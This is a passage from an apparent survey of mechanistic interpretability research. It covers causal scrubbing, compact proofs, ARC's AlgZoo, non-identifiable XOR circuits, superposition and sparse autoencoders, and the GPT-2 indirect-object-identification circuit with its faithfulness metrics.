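Some of the missing 65 per cent is less damaging to the original account than it seems, because the induction heads still match against the current token. Three first-layer heads attend mostly to copies of that token, and so add a transformed version of it to the residual stream. The induction heads' queries depend on this version as well as on the raw embedding, so they use more sources for the token's identity than the simple account includes.

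Using the last three tokens is a more substantial change. It suggests that the heads respond more strongly when a longer string matches, as when X A B is followed later by X A. Olah's correction to the 2021 diagram suggested something similar for a different model.

The table also shows why a high score is not enough. One hypothesis scored 91 per cent because it contained almost no claims about four of the first-layer heads, which ran as normal. A hypothesis under which every value is relevant would score 100 per cent and explain nothing. The team preferred the later versions, which scored 86 and 89 per cent, because they explain more of what those heads do.

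Even the last version is partly a list of exceptions. The previous-token head behaves unusually around certain quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at "to" and full stops. The team grouped all these cases as "atypical", although the head does different things in them, and acknowledged that this was somewhat wrong. The last version also left 11 per cent of the gap unexplained. The team said its hypotheses were neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a person. They identify which paths and positions matter, but often not what the model computes there. The share recovered was lower when the team measured the loss on all tokens instead of the selected ones.

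### Agreement that ends with the familiar data

The share of loss recovered is an average, so it depends on the texts used to measure it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones.

The models were two-layer transformers, with MLPs and one attention head per layer, trained on strings of balanced brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The models did this almost perfectly even for arrangements they hadn't seen in training, and with about 75 per cent accuracy for deeper nesting.

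The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention using methods common in interpretability work. One method keeps only the few directions in which keys and queries vary most. With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket arrangements. On unfamiliar ones, its predictions differed considerably while the original continued to work, so studying only the simplified version would lead someone to underestimate the original.

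Another simplification gave all of the head's attention to its highest-scoring position. This doesn't depend on any sample of data, but it was still unfaithful on only one test set, the one with deeper nesting. It did slightly better than the original there, so researchers relying on it would have overestimated how well the model generalises.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java functions, and simplified versions were less faithful to them on other programming languages. The gaps tended to be larger when a prediction requires precise use of one particular feature, and smaller when many local clues point to the answer. This is a concern for researchers who study synthetic tasks, because they usually try to explain precise, rule-like computations.

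### Proofs that cover every input

Proving something about all inputs is one way to avoid depending on a sample. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had a single attention head and no MLP layer. On average, the models were correct on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

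The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input 3, 17, 41, 40, the head therefore gives about 77 per cent of its attention to 41, nearly all the rest to 40, and almost none to the other two. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01 per cent of inputs.

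Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the model's accuracy. A bound of 70 per cent guarantees that the model answers at least 70 per cent of inputs correctly. Where the explanation doesn't establish what part of the model does, the proof has to assume the worst case. The researchers judge a proof by how close its bound is to the true accuracy and how much computation it needs. Someone who understands a model well should be able to prove a close bound without checking every case.

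Even without understanding a small model, one can check it by running it on every input. If each input is four numbers from a vocabulary of 64, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, which is few enough to run. Each additional number multiplies the total by 64. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to check.

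The simplest way to save work relies on the head forming a weighted average. If the model is right whenever the input consists of its largest number, its last number and copies of at most one other, it is also right when the input mixes several other numbers. This leaves around 64³ combinations to check. A shorter proof also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the attended number. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

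| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2 |
| Also approximate the attention table and the direct path by their main patterns | 2 million | 61.0 |
| Use cheaper bounds on the errors of both approximations | 2 million | 28.3 |

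The approach saves more computation as the inputs get longer. For models that name the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The second proof in the table guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy for these models in under two minutes.

Across 102 kinds of proof, those that used more understanding of the model were shorter but gave looser bounds, because a short proof replaces parts of the model with approximations and has to allow for their errors. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds were tighter for models that the approximation fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore regards compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

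The main obstacle is error with no known structure. The attention table is a product of several matrices. In that product, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest adds little error. But multiplying the matrices out takes a lot of computation, and a shorter proof would approximate each matrix separately. It would then have to assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. That assumption made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless.

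If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs must allow for a sum of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up from layer to layer. If so, the problem would get worse in deeper models, even for researchers who understood all the main mechanisms. The models in this study had one layer, and the proofs led to no important new insight into how they work. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

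### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, pursues such estimates. In 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge. Some are transformers, but the three that ARC describes in detail are recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time and update a short list of numbers after each one. These three were trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

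For ARC, explaining a model means estimating its loss or accuracy deductively from the weights. The obvious alternative is sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and averaging the results. If the true accuracy is 95.3 per cent, an estimate from 1,000 inputs will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points, and one from 10,000 by about 0.2. ARC conjectures that some deductive method, given suitable advice about the model, can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

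ARC reserves the term "full understanding" for explanations that pass a stricter test, which it calls surprise accounting. Each check that happens to come out right adds bits of surprise to a total. A check that would succeed half the time by chance adds one bit, and one that would succeed one time in 2,048 adds 11. ARC then adds any surprise about the model's accuracy that remains after the explanation. It considers the model fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

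The smallest worked example has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The difference between the model's two logits has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different coefficients in each of six wedge-shaped regions of the input space. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, which contain the nearly tied inputs, the two coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048. The model therefore errs only on a sliver of inputs, about one in 13,000, very close to the measured error rate. Finding this by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

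The explanation uses 14 bits to check the signs and sizes of weights, 4 bits to compare coefficients in four regions, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities. ARC considers the 40-bit total a plausible match for the optimisation that went into the model.

The next model has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Even at this size, checking its regions one by one would be too cumbersome to count as an explanation, so ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they "more-or-less" understand this model, but they are less sure than they were about the previous one.

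They did not succeed with a model of 432 parameters, which uses 16 neurons to read ten numbers. Its accuracy is 95.3 per cent. Several of its neurons make sense. One holds the largest number before the latest input (or zero, if all were negative), and another holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds it. After the inputs 0.4 and 1.2, these neurons hold about 0.4 and 0.8. If 0.9 comes next, they change to 1.2 and 0. A third neuron holds the amount by which the latest input falls short of the largest number so far, and two more do the same, except that each ignores one other recent input. The researchers built a model by hand from 22 neurons of this general kind, and it is right 99 per cent of the time.

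But most of the trained model's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to neurons in their handmade model. They also couldn't track the errors from treating small weights as zero, and these errors grow as the neurons become more complex. They therefore can't estimate the model's accuracy from what they know about it. ARC says it would consider a method that matches sampling on this model a major breakthrough.

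One reader soon took up the challenge in a comment titled *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*. The reader described four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in those neurons, but the reader hadn't examined ten others and only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour. Another reader in the thread found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy, and that the model represents position as a phase that rotates over time. Neither account included the accuracy estimate ARC had asked for. As someone pointed out in a reply, the correlations would have to come from the weights, not from observing the model as it ran.

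ARC reported progress on a related problem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026). Its method uses no samples and is substantially more efficient than sampling for networks with many neurons per layer. These networks are untrained, with random weights, so they contain no learned algorithm to discover, and with so many neurons their average behaviour is comparatively regular. AlgZoo's models are narrow and trained, so the result doesn't solve them. Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026) still described such models as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

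ARC argues that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand large models completely should first be able to explain these tiny ones. This is persuasive if "completely" is used in ARC's sense. It applies less to partial explanations, because a large model might do some things in a more orderly way than a small one trained to do its task with only 16 neurons.

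### Several explanations for one network

Researchers may also find more than one explanation that passes their tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied MLPs so small that they could list nearly all the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

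"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits in a small network that each give the right answers when the rest of the network is removed. Treating each neuron as a logic gate gave an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its value is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. If the neuron counts as "on" above a threshold of 0.25, it computes OR, but if the threshold is 0.75, it computes AND. The activations alone don't determine which threshold is right.

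Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for sets of neurons that behave like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when an experimenter changes the neurons' values. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. With only four possible inputs, many circuits will inevitably give the same answers. The intervention result is more worrying than the number of circuits because interventions are supposed to separate real mechanisms from coincidences.

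The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as network width increased from two to five neurons per layer, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. The same effect might help with language models, which learn many tasks. But the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, so a more realistic task doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

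Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one is right either, because many candidates were equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for an entirely different algorithm just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, including those it would otherwise leave out.

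### Whether these standards ask too much

Not everyone will agree that an explanation must be unique, provable or better than sampling. In reply to their own result, Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations may be acceptable if each one lets people predict or control the model. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that are based on different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. In an earlier dispute, Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions may activate pathways that a model doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of its mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still allowed prediction and control.

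Compact proofs can also make understanding look worse than it is. Someone who knows that a model attends to large numbers and copies them can predict nearly all its answers, even if their shortest proofs guarantee an accuracy of only 60 or 70 per cent. Gross and colleagues would reply that the shortfall reflects a real gap in understanding, since nobody can explain why the small errors cancel. Whether this gap matters depends on whether an explanation has to cover noise as well as the main mechanism.

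However, predicting a model's answers on ordinary inputs is too weak a test of a mechanistic explanation. A person who knows only that the model names the largest number can predict 99.9 per cent of its answers. A mechanistic explanation can improve on that only where the model departs from the task, as it does with very small numbers, or on inputs unlike those in the tests. A simplified explanation can fail in these same cases, as happened with the bracket models.

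ARC mostly works towards matching sampling, which is an easier goal than full understanding, and says it cares more about applications than about understanding for its own sake. One application is estimating the probability of very rare outputs. If a model does something harmful on one input in a billion, a million random samples will almost certainly miss it. A deductive estimate could be useful there even if it didn't help anyone understand the model.

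## Superposition and sparse autoencoders, from toy models to frontier models, 2022 to 2025

Elhage and colleagues had already run into ARC's difficulty with individual neurons in 2021, in the MLP layers of language models. The non-linear step in those layers rules out the matrix products they used for attention-only models.

Neurons are the obvious units for interpreting an MLP layer's activations, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

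Superposition would explain this, since a model with more features than neurons has to use the same neurons for several features. The units to look for would then be directions in activation space, each a particular mixture of neurons.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks in which they knew the features in advance. The input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to compress it into a shorter list, then tries to restore the original:

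output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

loss = sum over features i of Iᵢ × (xᵢ − outputᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ is the weight of feature i's error in the loss. The researchers varied importance and sparsity (how often the features are zero).

Each column of W gives one feature's direction in the compressed space. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products of these directions, which measure how much they overlap. With five equally important features, two dimensions, and each feature active on 5 per cent of inputs, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart, so the dot products for unit vectors are 0.31 and −0.81. The table shows the outputs when b is zero and each active feature has the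 value 1.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and the two positive ones remain as small errors. The trained network reduces these errors with a slightly negative b and compensates by making its vectors slightly longer than unit length. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, the strongest output is for feature 2, which is inactive.

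Such failures are tolerable only if they are rare. If each of the five features is active on 5 per cent of inputs, two or more are active together on about 2 per cent. If each were active on half of inputs, this would happen on 81 per cent.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for two equally important features and a single dimension. The network can store one feature and always output the average for the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Let p be the probability that a feature is active. The first option has an average loss of p/3 − p²/4, the variance of the missing feature. The second has no loss unless both features are active and partly cancel, so its average loss is p²/3 if b is zero. Storing both is therefore better when p is below 4/7. Its loss is about a nineteenth of the first option's at p = 0.05 and four times as large at p = 1. If the second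 feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 0.16.

When Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and importance of features, the trained networks switched abruptly between these strategies. Without the ReLU, a network gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition, not just store them. The task was to output the absolute value of each of 100 inputs using 40 neurons. An exact solution needs two neurons per input, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle only 20 inputs exactly. When the inputs were sparse enough, the trained networks approximated the function for more inputs than they had neurons.

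### What this implies for language models

The experiments show that superposition can arise in small networks trained on sparse features. The claim that it also explains polysemantic neurons in language models is an inference. As evidence for this, Elhage and colleagues noted that many neurons in the absolute-value networks respond strongly to one feature and weakly to others, as researchers had observed in language models. They expected superposition to occur outside the toy model too, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes, which they thought might be peculiar to it.

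A neuron can also have several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together in the text, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

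The Anthropic team had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed that regularisation or noise during training can also produce such neurons. Barez and colleagues therefore still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and some recent work they cite finds MLP neurons more interpretable than this history suggests.

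### How a sparse autoencoder works

Having failed to train models with clean neurons, Bricken and colleagues tried to decompose an ordinary model after training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that takes an activation vector x from the model and computes a value for each feature in a dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions:

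x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of the decoder matrix W_d are the directions, each of length one. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b_e and b_d to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the values in f)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, the L1 penalty, favours explanations that use few features. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers fix the length of the directions because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions by the same factor.

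A dictionary usually has more features than the activation vector has entries, so many different sums of features give the same vector. The penalty favors the sum whose coefficients have the smallest total. In the pentagon, the direction of feature 2 equals 1.62 times the sum of directions 1 and 3. Using feature 2 alone gives a total of 1, while using features 1 and 3 gives 3.24, so the SAE uses feature 2. This is usually right if the features are sparse. But if the model did activate features 1 and 3 together, the SAE would wrongly mark feature 2 as active.

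More powerful algorithms for this problem exist, but Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE, partly because it can process billions of activations and partly because its encoder resembles an MLP layer. A stronger algorithm might recover information from the activations that the model itself can't use.

### From 512 neurons to 131,072 features

Their main model had one attention layer and an MLP layer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and examined a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. Of these, 168 never activated on 100 million examples, and 292 activated on fewer than one in a million.

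One of the remaining features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25 per cent where the feature is barely active to 98 per cent where it is most active. Removing the feature makes the model less likely to predict Arabic characters in Arabic text. No single neuron is equivalent to the feature. Its direction has sizeable contributions from 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

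The team chose this example because it is easy to check. To assess more typical features, one author rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't guess what the unit represented. In an automated test, Claude wrote a description of each feature and neuron, then used the description to judge which tokens that unit promotes. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, against 50 per cent for guessing.

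To measure coverage, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The model kept 79 per cent of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides with 4,096 features, and 94.5 per cent with 131,072. Making the dictionary 32 times as large removed about three quarters of the remaining gap, and they expected each further gain to need more and more features.

These percentages also don't test whether anyone understands the features. The reconstruction uses each feature's exact value on each token, not the value predicted from a description such as "Arabic script". A stricter test would replace the exact values with those predictions. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this directly for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 on a single 4,096-token text.

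### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), by another Anthropic team, applied SAEs to the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The dictionaries had 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, according to an online summary, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. The summary describes hand-picked features for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science, followed by automated checks of whether most features were interpretable.

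Gao and colleagues at OpenAI extended sparse autoencoders to GPT-4 in 2024. They replaced the L1 penalty with a rule that only the k features with the largest values can be active on any token. Barez and colleagues report that researchers now commonly set k between 32 and 150.

Sparse autoencoders have therefore scaled from a one-layer model to some of the most capable models of their time, and still find features that people can name. But these dictionaries describe activations at one place in the model, and don't show how the model computes a feature from earlier ones or how later layers use it.

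As with causal scrubbing, a high share of recovered loss can hide a large omission. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 10 when researchers set the residual stream at one layer to zero. A dictionary that recovers 98 per cent of the difference leaves a loss of 2.16. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a model with about a third of the parameters would have the same loss. Similarly, when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with its dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with far less computation. A dictionary may therefore omit what distinguishes a frontier model from its predecessors.

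### No fixed number of parts

Besides adding new features, a larger dictionary can split a feature from a smaller one into several, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. Another dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical prose.

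"Towards Monosemanticity" suggests that the model has some ideal set of features, many of them very similar, and that a small dictionary summarises this set. Feature splitting in larger dictionaries is then useful, because researchers can choose how much detail they want. The three base64 features support this view, since each had a distinct role. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text, a distinction the researchers hadn't thought to look for.

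But splitting could also continue without reaching natural units. Language models use circles to represent numbers, for example, and Engels and colleagues found similar circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. An SAE can reconstruct every point on a circle from three directions 120 degrees apart, with at most two active at once. Rotating all three by 40 degrees works equally well, so none of them has a special meaning. Reconstructing a point midway between two of these directions takes a total activation of 2, whereas a direction pointing straight at it would take only 1. The penalty on total activation therefore favors cutting the circle into more pieces as the dictionary grows, although the model may use the circle as a single object.

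Defenders can reply that a feature need not be one-dimensional, and that researchers could afterwards group the directions into which an SAE splits a circle. This would preserve the general idea of decomposing activations into parts, but the SAE's list of directions still wouldn't be a list of the model's parts.

Training for a small total activation also causes feature absorption, which Barez and colleagues describe using work by Chanin and colleagues. A dictionary may contain one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but the S feature often isn't. Suppose the two properties have directions at right angles, and both have the value 1. Two separate features would need a total activation of 2. One feature that points between the two directions needs only 1.41 and reconstructs the activation just as well. The "short" feature therefore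 absorbs part of the S direction, and the S feature is no longer active on every word that starts with S.

Absorption is more harmful than splitting if someone uses a feature as a detector. A feature that appears to mean "starts with S" would miss some words that start with S, and looking at the examples where it is active would never reveal this. One can find the missed words by training a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, and looking for inputs where the probe detects the property but the feature is inactive.

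### Different runs, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose found that training an SAE again from different random weights often gives different features, which shouldn't happen if SAEs recovered a model's own units. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, fewer than half the features may stay the same between runs on the same data. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary.

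This seems to conflict with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who trained a second one-layer transformer from different random weights. Features in the first had a median correlation of 0.72 with their closest match in the second, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But a correlation of 0.72 leaves room for considerable differences, and the median gives little information about the less similar half of the features. The two results also concern different kinds of model. They are compatible if a common core of features recurs and a long tail doesn't. Many of the features that matter for safety could be in this tail, since dangerous topics are rare in most text.

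The theory gives little reason to expect a unique answer from dictionary learning. The method can provably recover the true directions if they overlap little and only a few are active at once, but Barez and colleagues consider substantial overlap probably unavoidable in large language models. Correlations between features add to the problem. The toy models mostly used independent features, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that real models pack related features much more densely than the toy theory had suggested.

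### Features without a trained model

Text is full of patterns, so an SAE may find features that belong to the data rather than the model. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. It found many features for single tokens, such as "file" or a full stop. Others were active in scattered pieces of LaTeX or code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the data alone would produce.

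In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers can receive automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained transformers. A random network still carries information about which token it has just read, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. So a high score shows that a description fits the inputs that activate a feature, but not that the model learned to compute anything.

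Interventions provide better evidence. An SAE is trained without any information about how later parts of the model use the activations, so when removing the Arabic feature specifically harms the prediction of Arabic text, the SAE can't have copied that effect from its training data. The objection from random networks therefore applies mainly to claims supported only by examples and automatic descriptions.

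### Are the dictionaries useful?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using SAEs on practical tasks, where even an incomplete dictionary might have been valuable. One task was to recognise harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. Classifiers built on SAE features did worse at this than linear probes trained directly on the model's activations. The team then made basic SAE research a lower priority.

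This was an awkward result, because a probe takes much less compute to train than an SAE and doesn't require decomposing the model. If the SAE had isolated the concept of harmful intent, a classifier using it should have worked well on unfamiliar requests. The classifier may have fallen short partly because reconstructions discard information that the probe can use. Absorption would also make any detector that relies on a few features miss some cases.

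Defenders of SAEs answer that this is the wrong kind of task. A probe requires researchers to know what they are looking for and have labelled examples of it. SAEs require neither, so they can reveal concepts that nobody had thought to label, such as base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend supervised methods for investigating a known concept and say that SAEs were designed for exploration.

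The reply is convincing for exploration, where even one surprising feature can be useful if interventions confirm it. It is not convincing for the larger goal of 2022, when Elhage and colleagues wanted to list all of a model's features so that researchers could eventually rule out certain harmful behaviours. The absence of a feature from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because another run or a larger dictionary might contain a feature for it.

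Researchers have also improved the SAEs themselves. The L1 penalty reduces the values of features that are clearly present. If the right value is a, the SAE minimises (a − f)² + λf and arrives at a − λ/2, so with a = 1 and λ = 0.4 it reports 0.8. Several designs avoid this shrinkage:

- Gated SAEs decide whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and leave values above it unchanged.
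- Top-k SAEs, the type used on GPT-4, keep the k largest values.
- Batch top-k SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that complicated tokens can use more features than simple ones.

These variants reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. However, Barez and colleagues report that such gains don't reliably improve results on downstream tasks. More accurate reconstruction also doesn't make the dictionary unique. Miller and colleagues (2026) go further and change the model too. They fine-tuned a language model together with its SAE while keeping the feature directions nearly at right angles, which makes the decomposition easier to recover. The resulting features describe the altered model, so this helps most if developers are willing to use that model instead of the original.

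Even a reliable list of features would not show how they connect. In the pentagon, the matrix WᵀW links unrelated features with a weight of 0.31 only because their directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. On a single prompt most features are inactive, so most of these false connections have no effect. To describe the model on all prompts, however, researchers have to separate the false connections from the real ones. Olah and colleagues consider this a central obstacle to such a description, and say they studied attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid it.

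## Circuits in large models, from one type of prompt to single answers, 2022 to 2026

To trace how the parts of a pretrained model work together, researchers have narrowed the behaviour they explain, first to how the model handles one type of sentence and later to its answer to a single prompt.

### One type of sentence in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The team filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

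To solve the task, a model can find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out this procedure.

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | Brings information about "John" to this position |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals a repetition |
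| Induction | The second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and sends a similar signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | The last word | Attends to the second "John" and turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | The last word | Attends to "Mary" and copies it |
| Negative name mover | The last word | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | The last word | Copies "Mary" if the ordinary name movers are missing |

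The researchers worked backwards from the logits with a method they call path patching. It changes a head's output only along a chosen route, such as the one to the queries of the name movers, whereas ordinary activation patching changes the output for everything downstream. When the researchers patched the route from the four S-inhibition heads to those queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

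The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. The induction heads help supply that position. They attend as the 2021 account describes, but here their output marks a position in the sentence instead of predicting the next token. Recognising a head's type is therefore not enough to determine what it does in a new circuit.

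Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the activations outside it with their averages over sentences that contain three different names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

The second test, completeness, is meant to catch missing duplicates. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them is faithful but incomplete. The team therefore removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the resulting logit differences F:

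incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This difference should be small for every set K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit also had to be minimal, meaning that every head in it must matter under some condition. Each head passed this test because, once certain other heads were gone, removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value.

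Removing all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because eight backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to such losses. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so the completeness test was needed to reveal that those heads were missing.

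The team also used this account to find a way to confuse the model. If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, repeating "Mary", the correct answer, in an extra sentence should cause mistakes. With that sentence added, the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The team acknowledges that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that the circuit doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary" in them. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task when every MLP layer after the first is removed.

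### What a faithfulness score measures

The figure of 87 per cent depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other ways. They replaced individual connections instead of whole heads, used values from another sentence instead of an average, and ablated heads at all positions instead of only at positions outside the circuit's description. The scores ranged from below 0, where the circuit prefers the wrong name, to above 100 per cent, where it prefers the right one more strongly than the full model does. When they tested exactly the connections and positions specified in the original circuit, the median score was well above 100 per cent.

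The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating percentages. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100 per cent. Averaging the two sentences' percentages instead gives (75 + 200) / 2, or 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave them the lower score. Some individual sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matches the model much better on average than case by case.

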